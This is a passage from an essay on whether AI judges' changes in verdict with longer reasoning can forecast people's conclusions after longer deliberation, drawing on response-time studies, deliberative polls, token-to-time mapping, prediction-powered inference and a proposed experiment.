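| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer |

On the ARC puzzles, people who failed had spent less time than people who succeeded, while models that failed had written more than models that succeeded. The models still tended to write more on puzzles that took people longer, but the correlations were low (0.16 to 0.30).

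The intuitive judgments show a similar pattern, but the difference for people could be due to chance. Relational reasoning is an exception, since successful attempts were longer for both people and models. When Wang analyzed people and models together on the questions they shared, models again appeared to write more when they failed, but each model had made only five to eight errors, too few to be sure.

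Some people gave up early on the ARC puzzles they failed, but others failed after a lot of work. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had a median of 79, so people don't always give up while models keep going. People probably spent part of the extra time on successful attempts filling in the grid, because the difference in time between successful and failed attempts shrank by about half once Wang accounted for the number of edits.

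The data also can't be used to track one person or one model across repeated attempts. The released records don't identify the people, so those who succeeded may have been more careful or more skilled than those who failed. Each model tried each puzzle once, so the comparison is between a model that failed and other models that succeeded. It doesn't establish that a single model, such as DeepSeek-R1, would write more when it fails a puzzle than when it solves the same one.

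Other evidence does suggest that very long reasoning is often a sign that something has gone wrong. On the ARC puzzles, failed reasoning contained more phrases such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful reasoning of the same length, and on relational reasoning tasks it was more repetitive. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe or intend. Errors clustered among the longest responses, most clearly on the most complex of the three benchmarks.

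If this holds up, people who spend longer on a puzzle are more likely to have solved it, while models that write more are more likely to have gone wrong. It would then be a mistake to treat a model's longest chains of reasoning as a stand-in for a person's most thorough thinking.

### Shared difficulty is not a shared path

Suppose that people and models agreed perfectly about which questions are costly. We still couldn't use a model's curve to predict a person's, as these made-up figures for the probability of "yes" illustrate:

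| Question | Person's time | Model's tokens | Person, quick → considered | Model, short → long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 s | 200 | 80% → 85% | 85% → 90% |
| B | 20 s | 800 | 50% → 85% | 50% → 20% |
| C | 60 s | 2,400 | 40% → 10% | 40% → 75% |

The model uses exactly 40 tokens for each second the person takes, so the correlation between tokens and time is 1. On questions B and C, however, the model's answer moves in the opposite direction to the person's. The person's quick answers are a better prediction of their considered answers than the model's prediction is.

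Evans wrote *h*(*x*; *t*) for a person's judgment about question *x* after time *t*. We can write *m*(*x*; *b*) for a model's judgment after *b* tokens. The studies in this section measure shared difficulty by comparing when the person stops with when the model stops, over many questions. Using one curve to predict the other would require a shared path, which means that the change in *m*(*x*; *b*) from a small budget to a large one helps predict the change in *h*(*x*; *t*) from a short time to a long one, on the same question.

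Response-time data can't show whether people and models follow the same path as they reason, because each person answers each question only once, and we can't see what they would have said earlier or later. Evans and colleagues (2018) did collect several answers from the same person, but they had no reasoning model to compare them with. It also remains unclear how accuracy and commitment to an answer develop as a model reasons, according to *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026).

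The same questions tend to be hard for people and models, but this doesn't show that both would reach the same answers after longer deliberation. In Arthur's experiment, people were right 84.6% of the time on questions that at least three-quarters of the models got right, and 48.7% of the time on questions that at least three-quarters got wrong. Each question had only two options, so people were split almost evenly on the second group. About half of them gave the models' shared wrong answer, which doesn't show what the other half would conclude if they thought for longer.

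The closest thing to a comparison of the paths people and models take is a test of whether thinking helps or hurts them on the same tasks. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* tested models, with and without a written chain of thought, on six tasks from psychology that people do worse on when they deliberate. The models also did worse with reasoning on three of the six. Thinking can therefore affect people and models in the same direction, but people doing worse on a task didn't reliably predict that models would too. The paper also compared whole tasks, while a forecast would have to get the direction right for individual questions.

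If people and models find the same questions hard, that could still help identify questions where a quick human verdict is unreliable and slow review is worthwhile. It doesn't indicate which way slow review would move the verdict.

### Time people choose and time they are given

Another limitation of response times is that people decide for themselves when to stop. Arthur set no time limit but told participants to answer as quickly as they could while staying accurate. The whole study took 9.2 minutes on average, so participants spent an average of less than 14 seconds on each of the 40 questions. Since people answered when they felt ready, their response times don't show what would have happened if Arthur had asked everyone to think for ten minutes.

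Wang describes the decision to stop with a standard idea from research on the costs of thinking. If *V* is the expected value of giving the best answer available now, and *κ* is the cost of one more step of thought, it is worth continuing when

expected increase in *V* from one more step > *κ*

A person may stop after ten seconds because the answer is already clear or because they have no idea how to make progress. Someone who was stuck might benefit a lot from a hint or a library, while someone who already had the right answer would gain nothing from more time. Response time also changes with *κ*. For example, a bonus for correct answers could make people think for longer without making the question any harder.

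Because people choose how long to spend on each question, a plot of accuracy against response time can slope downward even when more time helps. Suppose people answer an easy question in 5 seconds and are right 95% of the time, but take 30 seconds on a hard question and are right 60% of the time. The plot would show accuracy falling from 95% to 60% as people take longer. But if people had been stopped after 5 seconds on the hard question, perhaps only half would have been right, in which case the extra 25 seconds helped.

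Wang's data on the ARC puzzles show this reversal. People were less likely to solve the puzzles that took them longer, but among attempts at the same puzzle, the longer ones succeeded more often. When Wang pooled all the attempts, the two effects nearly canceled out, so successful and failed attempts appeared to take about the same time.

Neither pattern measures the effect of giving people more time. For that, an experimenter has to set the time, ideally at random, so that it doesn't depend on how hard the person finds the question or how well they are doing. Wang proposes an experiment of this kind for models, with randomly assigned token budgets and repeated runs on each question. It would estimate

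P(correct | the experimenter sets the budget to *b*, for this model and this question)

which can differ a great deal from the probability that a model is correct when it happens to stop after *b* tokens. The same distinction applies to people, and to verdicts that have no right answer. If someone thinks about a moral question for an hour because it troubles them, their verdict after that hour needn't resemble the one they would reach if a researcher paid them to spend an hour on a question they thought they had already settled.

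## Can machine curves help predict what a person would conclude with more time?

Researchers could use a judge's curve to predict a person's considered verdict in three ways, which differ in how much they trust the judge. The boldest is to take the judge's verdict after long reasoning as the person's own. A more careful way is to start with the person's fast judgment and add the amount the judge's verdict shifted with longer reasoning. The most cautious is to use the judge only to choose which questions people should review slowly.

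### Replacing, adjusting and flagging

As before, *h*(*x*; *t*) is a person's judgment about question *x* after *t* minutes, and *m*(*x*; *b*) is a model's judgment after *b* tokens. To connect the two, we need a map *τ* from tokens to minutes, where *τ*(*b*) is the human thinking time that *b* tokens correspond to.

Replacement is the simplest prediction:

*h*(*x*; *τ*(*b*)) ≈ *m*(*x*; *b*)

Adjustment starts from a fast judgment at time *t*₀ and adds some share *k* of the judge's change:

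*h*(*x*; *τ*(*b*)) ≈ *h*(*x*; *t*₀) + *k* × [*m*(*x*; *b*) − *m*(*x*; *b*₀)]

Here *b*₀ is the small budget that stands for *t*₀. Setting *k* to 1 predicts that the person's verdict will change as much as the judge's, and setting it to 0 predicts that it won't change. Researchers would estimate *k* from questions on which they already have slow verdicts.

Suppose that after 30 seconds Alice gives a statement a 30% chance of being true. A judge gives it 45% after a short chain of reasoning and 70% after a long one. Replacement predicts that Alice will end up at 70%, while adjustment with *k* = 1 adds the judge's 25-point change to her 30% and predicts 55%. If Alice had started at 90%, the sum would be an impossible 115%. Converting the probabilities to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), before adding avoids this problem and gives 55% in the first case and 96% in the second.

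The program can flag questions for Alice without predicting her verdict. It ranks them by how far the judge moved, |*m*(*x*; *b*) − *m*(*x*; *b*₀)|, and sends her the top of the list. Ought similarly hoped that systems that predict slow judgments would detect cases unlike any they had encountered, and might then ask a human for guidance.

Alice has made 1,000 fast judgments and has time to reconsider 100. If she would reverse a fifth of all her judgments, a random 100 will include about 20 reversals. If reversals are twice as common among the flagged questions, she will find about 40 by reconsidering those instead. The judge's verdicts need to change on the same questions as Alice's, but they don't have to be right or change in the same direction as hers.

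Flagging can still waste Alice's time. Evans and colleagues point out that a person's fast and slow judgments will be very similar on questions they find very easy or very difficult. A judge might change its mind about a hard question on which Alice would make no progress in a week. It might also keep the same wrong answer on questions where she would see the error, so some of the 100 reviews should go to unflagged questions picked at random.

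Replacement has the strictest requirements. The judge and the person must have the same endpoint, the map from tokens to minutes must be stable, and both conditions must hold for new questions as well as those researchers used to check them. Adjustment can work with different endpoints, but only if the judge and the person change proportionately. Flagging needs only a rough map and no common endpoint, but the link between the judge's changes and the person's must still hold for new questions.

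### A rough trial on deliberative polls

Existing data from deliberative polls allow a crude trial of replacement and adjustment. In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced material on an issue, bring them together to discuss it and question experts, and then survey them again. This is one of the few settings where researchers record opinions before and after days of deliberation.

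*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) used a 2017 poll on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors. Among people who took a side, 57.0% favored resuming at the start, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day session. For each of six models, the researchers built 498 agents from the records of real respondents, with their age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of both sides and then debated in groups of six for three rounds. The models' reasoning mode was off, so the extra computation went into the text of the debate.

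All six models ended with a majority for halting construction. Putting their figures into the two formulas gives these average errors for the panel's final share:

| Prediction | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Replacement: the agents' final share | 17.7 |
| Adjustment: the panel's first share plus the agents' full change | 16.8 |
| The panel's first share, unchanged | 2.2 |

Adjustment hardly helped, because some models' answers shifted far too much. Support for resuming among Qwen-3.8-flash's agents fell from 89% to 43%, and subtracting those 46 points from the panel's 57% gives a predicted final share of 11%.

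This is only one question, and the panel's overall share barely moved, so a prediction of "no change" is hard to improve on. Many individuals may still have changed sides in both directions. The organizers never released individual answers from the later surveys, so nobody can check whether the agents predicted who would switch.

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, covered more questions. They used America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative event with 526 American voters, and compared five models' answers before and after balanced briefings. GPT-5.1 answered 72 questions and the other four models answered 20. The models played the participants, given details such as party, age and income, though Claude, Llama and DeepSeek played only 100 of them. On five questions about the opposing party, scored from 0 to 10, people became slightly less hostile:

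| | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| People | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

Predicting no change would give an error of 0.21. Adding a model's full change would give errors between 0.23 and 1.21, so all five models do worse than predicting no change.

A smaller *k* could fix some of this. Passing on a fifth of Claude's change would predict the human average almost exactly. But GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction to people on four of the five questions about the other party and on 12 of 47 policy questions, so no single value of *k* would suit it. (With so few questions about the other party, that difference could be due to chance.)

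In a control experiment, Wali and Tayyab replaced the policy briefings with articles on pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility fell by 0.75 in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times the drop in people who spent their time on politics. Reading any long text can evidently produce much of a model's apparent change of mind. Anyone adding a model's change to a human judgment would first need to subtract the change that irrelevant text produces.

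These models read briefings or debated instead of reasoning privately for longer, so a reasoning judge might still do better. But more reasoning wouldn't remove another obstacle to adjustment. People use some of their extra time to recover from their own first mistakes, and a judge may not make the same ones. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* found that the framing of a choice shifted models' answers in the opposite direction from the usual human bias. If Alice would need a day to see past the framing of a question, a judge that was never misled in that way has no equivalent change to add.

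### Reasoning back to the quick label

The way developers train judges is a reason to doubt that longer reasoning leads judges and people to the same conclusion. Most human labels come from people who spent a few minutes at most. A judge rewarded for matching those labels learns to use its reasoning to predict them, so a larger reasoning budget may bring it closer to the rater's quick verdict but not to the one the rater would reach with more time.

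Suppose raters choose the more confident of two answers 70% of the time after 30 seconds, but only 40% of the time after checking the facts. A judge trained on the 30-second choices will do best by favoring confident answers, and longer reasoning gives it more room to detect which one sounds more confident. Its endpoint would then be the raters' 30-second judgment, *h*(*x*; 30 seconds), however large its reasoning budget.

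The best reply is that this depends on the kind of mistake in the labels. If a fifth of raters click the wrong button at random, a judge can't predict which ones will do so. Its best guess for each pair is still the answer that most raters prefer, so training on thousands of careless labels can produce a judge that is more careful than any of the raters. The judge will learn only the mistakes that raters share. Judges also learn from more than preference labels. They start as language models trained on a lot of careful writing, and many are also trained on mathematics and programming, where the reward depends on the right answer rather than on anyone's impression.

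So the objection is strongest where many people make the same mistake at first glance, such as trusting fluent prose. Researchers could test it by training one copy of a judge on labels people gave quickly and another on labels the same people gave slowly. If longer reasoning moves the first copy's judgments towards the second's, it is recovering something that the quick labels lack.

### Different values, different endpoints

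If people still disagree in the end, no judge can match all of them, even one that learned nothing from quick labels. If Alice cares most about liberty and Ben about equality, a year of reflection on tax policy might leave them further apart than they are now.

Some proposals for aligning AI assume that such differences would shrink. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition, roughly the idea that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticizes a story used to support it, in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist accept one another's arguments and discover that they agree. The paper argues that culture shapes our ethics at every level, with no shared human core underneath that extrapolation could uncover.

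Philosophers have built computer models of reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and particular judgments until they fit together. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, described in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, every simulated person is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but getting a whole community to settle on a small number of equilibria was still surprisingly difficult. So each person's curve can have an endpoint even if people don't all reach the same one.

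Freivogel's *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023) reports a more hopeful result. His simulations also failed to produce a unique outcome, but reflection did increase agreement. He concludes that reflective equilibrium is a pluralist account of justification, meaning it can support more than one view. These are formal models with simulated agents, so they show what is possible, not how far apart actual people would end up.

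The strongest reply for our purposes is that people don't need to reach the same conclusion, as long as more thought would change their judgments in the same way. If learning how a tax works would move both Alice and Ben five points towards supporting it, adjustment works for both because it starts from each person's own fast judgment. Many changes of mind are probably like this, since people with different values can still be missing the same facts.

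But the same fact can move people in opposite directions. One person may like a school reform more after learning that it will cut religious instruction, while another may like it less. In America in One Room, hostility towards the other party fell by 0.37 among Republicans and by only 0.07 among Democrats, so the same adjustment for both parties would have been wrong for at least one of them.

In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 American participants each talked to one of six chatbots. Most discussed policy proposals that earlier deliberative polls had covered, for ten minutes on average, while a control group discussed travel. Across 65 proposals, the average changes of opinion after the policy conversations were positively associated with the changes in the much longer polls. The control group showed no such association. Ten minutes of assisted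 thought can therefore give some information about the average effect of full deliberation.

The pattern of who changed was different, though. In the polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 on a ten-point scale, which wouldn't have happened if everyone had moved by the same amount. The gap didn't shrink at all after the chatbot conversations. A forecast based on the conversations might therefore get the average shift roughly right but miss that deliberation brought the two parties closer together.

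### The order of arguments

A person's endpoint may also depend on which considerations they happen to meet first. Suppose that someone starts at 50%, and that they will hear one argument for a claim and an equally strong one against it. On the log-odds scale, each is worth 2 units. Now suppose this person gives only half weight to any argument that contradicts what they currently believe:

- If the argument in favor comes first, they go from 0 to 2 and then back to 1, which is a probability of 73%.
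- If the argument against comes first, they go from 0 to −2 and then up to −1, which is 27%.

The same person has heard the same arguments in both cases but ends up on opposite sides. More time won't make the two versions agree, because neither has any arguments left to hear. If people are like this, "what Alice would conclude after long deliberation" may not have a single answer for a judge to predict.

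Models also seem to be path dependent, though not necessarily where people are. In a separate experiment by Jang and colleagues, groups of agents debated policy questions after starting all on one side, all on the other, or evenly split. On six of seven questions, the groups finished close together wherever they had started, but on five of the seven, the Korean public's actual opinion lay outside the range in which they finished. The endpoint was also easy to disturb, since far fewer agents changed sides when a single line in the prompt restated their starting position.

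The agents also gave great weight to their own words. In the reactor experiment, 81% to 93% switched sides when they read a counterargument labeled as their own previous turn. A model's chain of reasoning is entirely its own text, so an early argument could have a lasting influence on the verdict.

One reply is to predict a range of endpoints. Researchers can run a judge many times with the arguments in random order and count how often it reaches each verdict. If nearly every order leads to the same verdict, order isn't a problem for that judge, but if the verdicts split, the forecast should be that the result depends on the order. This fits well with Freivogel's pluralism, which holds that several endpoints can be justified. But a judge's verdicts may split on different questions from a person's, so researchers would need to check the range against the verdicts of people who had heard the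 arguments in different orders.

Another reply is that people can correct for order. Someone who knows they heard the prosecution's case first can review it after hearing the defense. Over a week of deliberation, with notes, this should remove much of the effect in the example. The reply is less convincing for very long reflection, where early choices about whom to talk to and what to read can change which arguments seem worth revisiting.

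A forecaster also has to choose what kind of deliberation to predict. Alice might reach one verdict by reading alone for a week and a different one by arguing with friends, and no curve can show which verdict should carry more authority. Alice could choose the procedure herself and extend it in small steps, endorsing each one before taking the next. That keeps the forecast tied to her own standards, though a long series of small steps can still lead somewhere she would have rejected at the start.

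### How many minutes is a token?

Replacement and adjustment both rely on the map *τ*, and it is harder to draw than it looks. To begin with, the budget that an experimenter requests may have little to do with the reasoning that a model does. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* recorded the average number of reasoning tokens that four models used at three requested limits:

| Model | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
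|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Raising the token limit eightfold increased Claude's reasoning by 42% and GPT-5.1's by 2%. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit in 79% of calls. Converting requested tokens to minutes of human deliberation would therefore be meaningless here, and the conversion would differ for each company's models. Researchers can count the tokens a model actually uses, but that number depends partly on the question, so two questions with the same budget may get quite different amounts of reasoning.

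We also can't use the correlations between human response times and models' reasoning length to convert tokens into human time, because the correlations would be the same whether a token stood for a second or an hour.

To convert a judge's token budget into minutes of human deliberation, researchers would have to find the budget at which the judge's verdicts best match people's verdicts for each deliberation time they have measured. Suppose that 300 tokens match one minute and 2,000 tokens match ten minutes. If the relationship is a power law, the budget grows as *t*^0.82, where *t* is deliberation time, and five eight-hour days correspond to about 183,000 tokens. If ten minutes matched 3,000 tokens instead, the exponent would be 1 and five days would correspond to 720,000 tokens. A 50% difference in one measurement therefore changes the extrapolated budget by a factor of about four.

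This matters a lot if the judge's verdict is still changing at 100,000 tokens, but little if the verdict has settled by then, since any larger budget gives the same answer.

In some cases, no map from an AI judge's reasoning tokens to human deliberation time can exist. If the judge's accuracy levels off at 82% and people reach 90% after a day with a library, no number of tokens gives the same accuracy as that day. People learn new facts in that time, while a judge without search tools has only what it already knows. Any map should therefore state what resources the judge and the people had, and it may have to change if those resources do.

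### New questions

Machine curves are appealing because researchers can produce one for any question. Even if no human has answered a question, an AI judge can reason about it for as long as its developers like. Evans and colleagues noted that a method that relies only on other people's judgments can't predict anything about such a question.

But *k* and *τ* are fitted to old questions and may not suit new ones. A *k* fitted to GPT-5.1's answers on policy would have been misleading for its answers about the opposing party, which mostly moved the wrong way. A researcher could not have predicted this from the policy answers.

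Some new questions also differ from the old ones because of how they were selected. For example, a correction fitted to ordinary lectures may fail on lectures a recommender picked for their high scores, because the judge will have overrated a larger share of them.

The natural response is to keep collecting some slow human verdicts on the new questions. There would be too few to rely on by themselves, but they could be used to correct a much larger number of machine verdicts.

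### Correcting many machine verdicts with a few slow human ones

Prediction-powered inference is a well-developed statistical method for this. It combines a small set of real measurements with a large set of machine predictions to give valid confidence intervals, without assuming anything about how the machine works (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, *Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2023).

Suppose we want the average slow human verdict over 10,000 questions. People deliberate slowly on a random sample of 100, and the judge gives a verdict on all 10,000. The estimate is

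*H* + *λ* × (*M*_all − *M*_sample)

where *H* is the average slow verdict on the 100 questions, *M*_sample is the judge's average on the same 100, *M*_all is the judge's average on the much larger set, and *λ* controls how much the judge counts.

Suppose people answer "yes" to 55% of the sample, while the judge outputs "yes" for 60% of the sample and 64% of the full set. The sample seems to contain a slightly smaller share of "yes" questions than the full set, so the human average is probably a little low by chance. With *λ* = 1, the estimate is 55 + (64 − 60) = 59%.

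If the judge is biased towards "yes", the bias raises both of its averages and cancels when we subtract one from the other. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed *λ*, even when the predictions are biased.

An older technique called control variates leads to nearly the same formula. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, used it to compare language models with fewer human labels. If *ρ* is the correlation between human and machine verdicts, the best choice of *λ* multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − *ρ*². With very many machine verdicts, *n* human labels then do the work of

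*n* / (1 − *ρ*²)

With a correlation of 0.7, 100 slow labels are as useful as about 196 (100 / 0.51), and with a correlation of 0.3, they are as useful as about 110.

The choice of *λ* matters when the judge is weak. The table shows how many ordinary labels 100 corrected ones are worth, assuming that human and machine verdicts vary by the same amount:

| Correlation | Full weight on the judge (*λ* = 1) | Best weight |
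|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 71 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 167 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 526 |

At a correlation of 0.3, giving the judge full weight is worse than ignoring it. *PPI++* (2023) chooses the weight, *λ*, from the data, so that it is small when the predictions are poor.

The savings so far have been modest. Zhou and colleagues needed up to 12.2% fewer human labels with an off-the-shelf judge and up to 24.8% fewer with one they had trained further, which imply correlations of about 0.35 and 0.5 between the judge's scores and the human labels. Those labels were ordinary preferences, and the correlation could be higher or lower for verdicts that people reach after days. Applying the method to such verdicts would show which. Even a weak judge might be worth using for five-day verdicts, because each takes 40 hours of human work, so a judge that provided as much information as ten extra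 verdicts would save 400 hours.

Human labels remain essential, however easy machine verdicts become to get. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that estimates of accuracy can't be corrected for the judge's bias without a set of human labels. It also finds that a corrected judge beats human labels alone only under some conditions.

#### Why the protection stops where the human data stop

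The correction measures the gap between the judge and people at the thinking time those people had. If the slow verdicts took eight minutes, the estimate is unbiased for what people conclude after eight minutes. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) states that, for this to hold, the labeled and unlabeled cases must come from the same distribution. A five-day verdict is a different quantity from an eight-minute one, so researchers can't treat it as a missing label in an eight-minute dataset.

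In the example, the estimate was 59%. Suppose people would say "yes" to only 44% of the questions after five days. The eight-minute data wouldn't show this, and another million machine verdicts would only slightly narrow the confidence interval around 59%. A longer reasoning budget for the judge wouldn't help either, because the correction would pull its average back to the eight-minute answer.

Estimates are more reliable between two sampled times. With slow verdicts at one hour and at one day, estimating the verdict at four hours requires assuming only that opinion doesn't change erratically in between. A forecast beyond one day depends entirely on the shape of the curve, which is the problem the correction was supposed to avoid.

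The method has two other limits. It corrects an average, so an overall adjustment of −5 points may average together questions that needed +20 and others that needed −30. It also needs a random sample. If Alice reviews only the questions that a judge has flagged, her slow verdicts won't represent the questions it didn't flag. Researchers can avoid this bias by giving every question a known chance of review and weighting the results, so that a question with a 1% chance counts ten times as much as one with a 10% chance.

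### The test nobody has run

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared people at several thinking times with models at several reasoning budgets, on the same questions, over more than a few seconds of human thought. Four come close in different ways:

| Study | Human verdicts | Machine verdicts | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nunes and colleagues | after 4 seconds or 15 seconds | at three effort settings | longer human times, and fast and slow verdicts from the same person |
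| Jang and colleagues | in three surveys, the last after a three-day session | before and after summaries and debate | reasoning budgets, and more than one question |
| Wali and Tayyab | before and after a deliberative event | before and after a briefing | reasoning budgets, and times in between |
| Hewitt and colleagues | before and after a chat, compared with earlier polls | none, as the models only talked to people | machine verdicts |

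The rule-breaking experiment by Nunes and colleagues is the closest in design to a test of this question. Claude Sonnet 5's answers moved in the opposite direction to people's, so adding its change to the fast human result would have predicted the slower human result less accurately than assuming no change.

A proper test would start with about 600 questions, half with checkable answers and half about preferences or values. It can include value questions because it tries to predict the person's own conclusion after longer thought, which exists whether or not the question has a right answer. The questions should be new, because models may already have learned the outcomes of old ones. All six models that Jang and colleagues tested could give the real Korean panel's decision, though hiding the reactors' name didn't bring their agents closer to that decision.

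Researchers would assign each person and question at random to a stopping time, and record a verdict at every earlier stage along the way:

| Stopping time | Number of cases | Hours of human work |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1,200 | 10 |
| 10 minutes | 600 | 100 |
| 1 hour | 300 | 300 |
| 1 day (8 hours) | 150 | 1,200 |
| 5 days (40 hours) | 100 | 4,000 |

That is 5,610 hours, or about $170,000 at $30 an hour. People may stick to an answer once they have given it, so some in the 10-minute and one-hour groups should answer only at the end. To measure path dependence, some of the one-day group should receive the same reading material in a different order.

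The researchers would give the same questions to one or more judges at budgets from zero to a few hundred thousand tokens, with perhaps 20 runs at each budget. They would record the tokens used as well as the limit requested. Because of the pasta result, they would also run a control in which the judge reads an equal amount of irrelevant text. If people can search the web, one version of the test should let the judge search it too.

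The forecasting would happen in two rounds. In the first, forecasters would see only the human verdicts reached within one hour and predict all the one-day and five-day verdicts, which tests extrapolation. In the second, they would see half of those longer verdicts, refit their formulas and predict the other half. The improvement over the first round would show how much seeing some of the longer verdicts helps. One subject, such as medicine or local politics, should be left out of the fitting data to test whether the formulas work on questions about a new subject.

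In the 2018 study simple methods did about as well as complicated ones, so any use of a machine curve should have to beat some simple predictions:

- the person's fast verdict, unchanged
- the fast verdict, made more confident by the average amount seen over the first hour
- a straight line through the person's own verdicts up to one hour
- other people's average verdict on the same question after an hour
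- the judge's verdict with no reasoning at all

The last of these shows whether the judge's curve helps predict slow human verdicts better than its opinion alone. If a judge predicts them equally well with no reasoning and with 100,000 tokens, it may be useful, but the reasoning has not improved its predictions.

People are less likely to change confident fast answers, so a program could flag likely reversals by picking the answers closest to 50%, or the questions on which people disagree. To be worth using, flagging the questions where the judge's answer changes would have to find more reversals than either rule.

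With 100 five-day verdicts, the researchers could detect only a fairly strong effect. If all 100 people changed their minds, coin flips would get the direction right about 50 times, give or take 5, so a forecaster would need to get around 60 right to do clearly better than chance. If only 40 changed their minds, the forecaster would need about 27 of the 40. The researchers should therefore run a small pilot first and drop the kinds of question on which people rarely change their minds after five days of thought.
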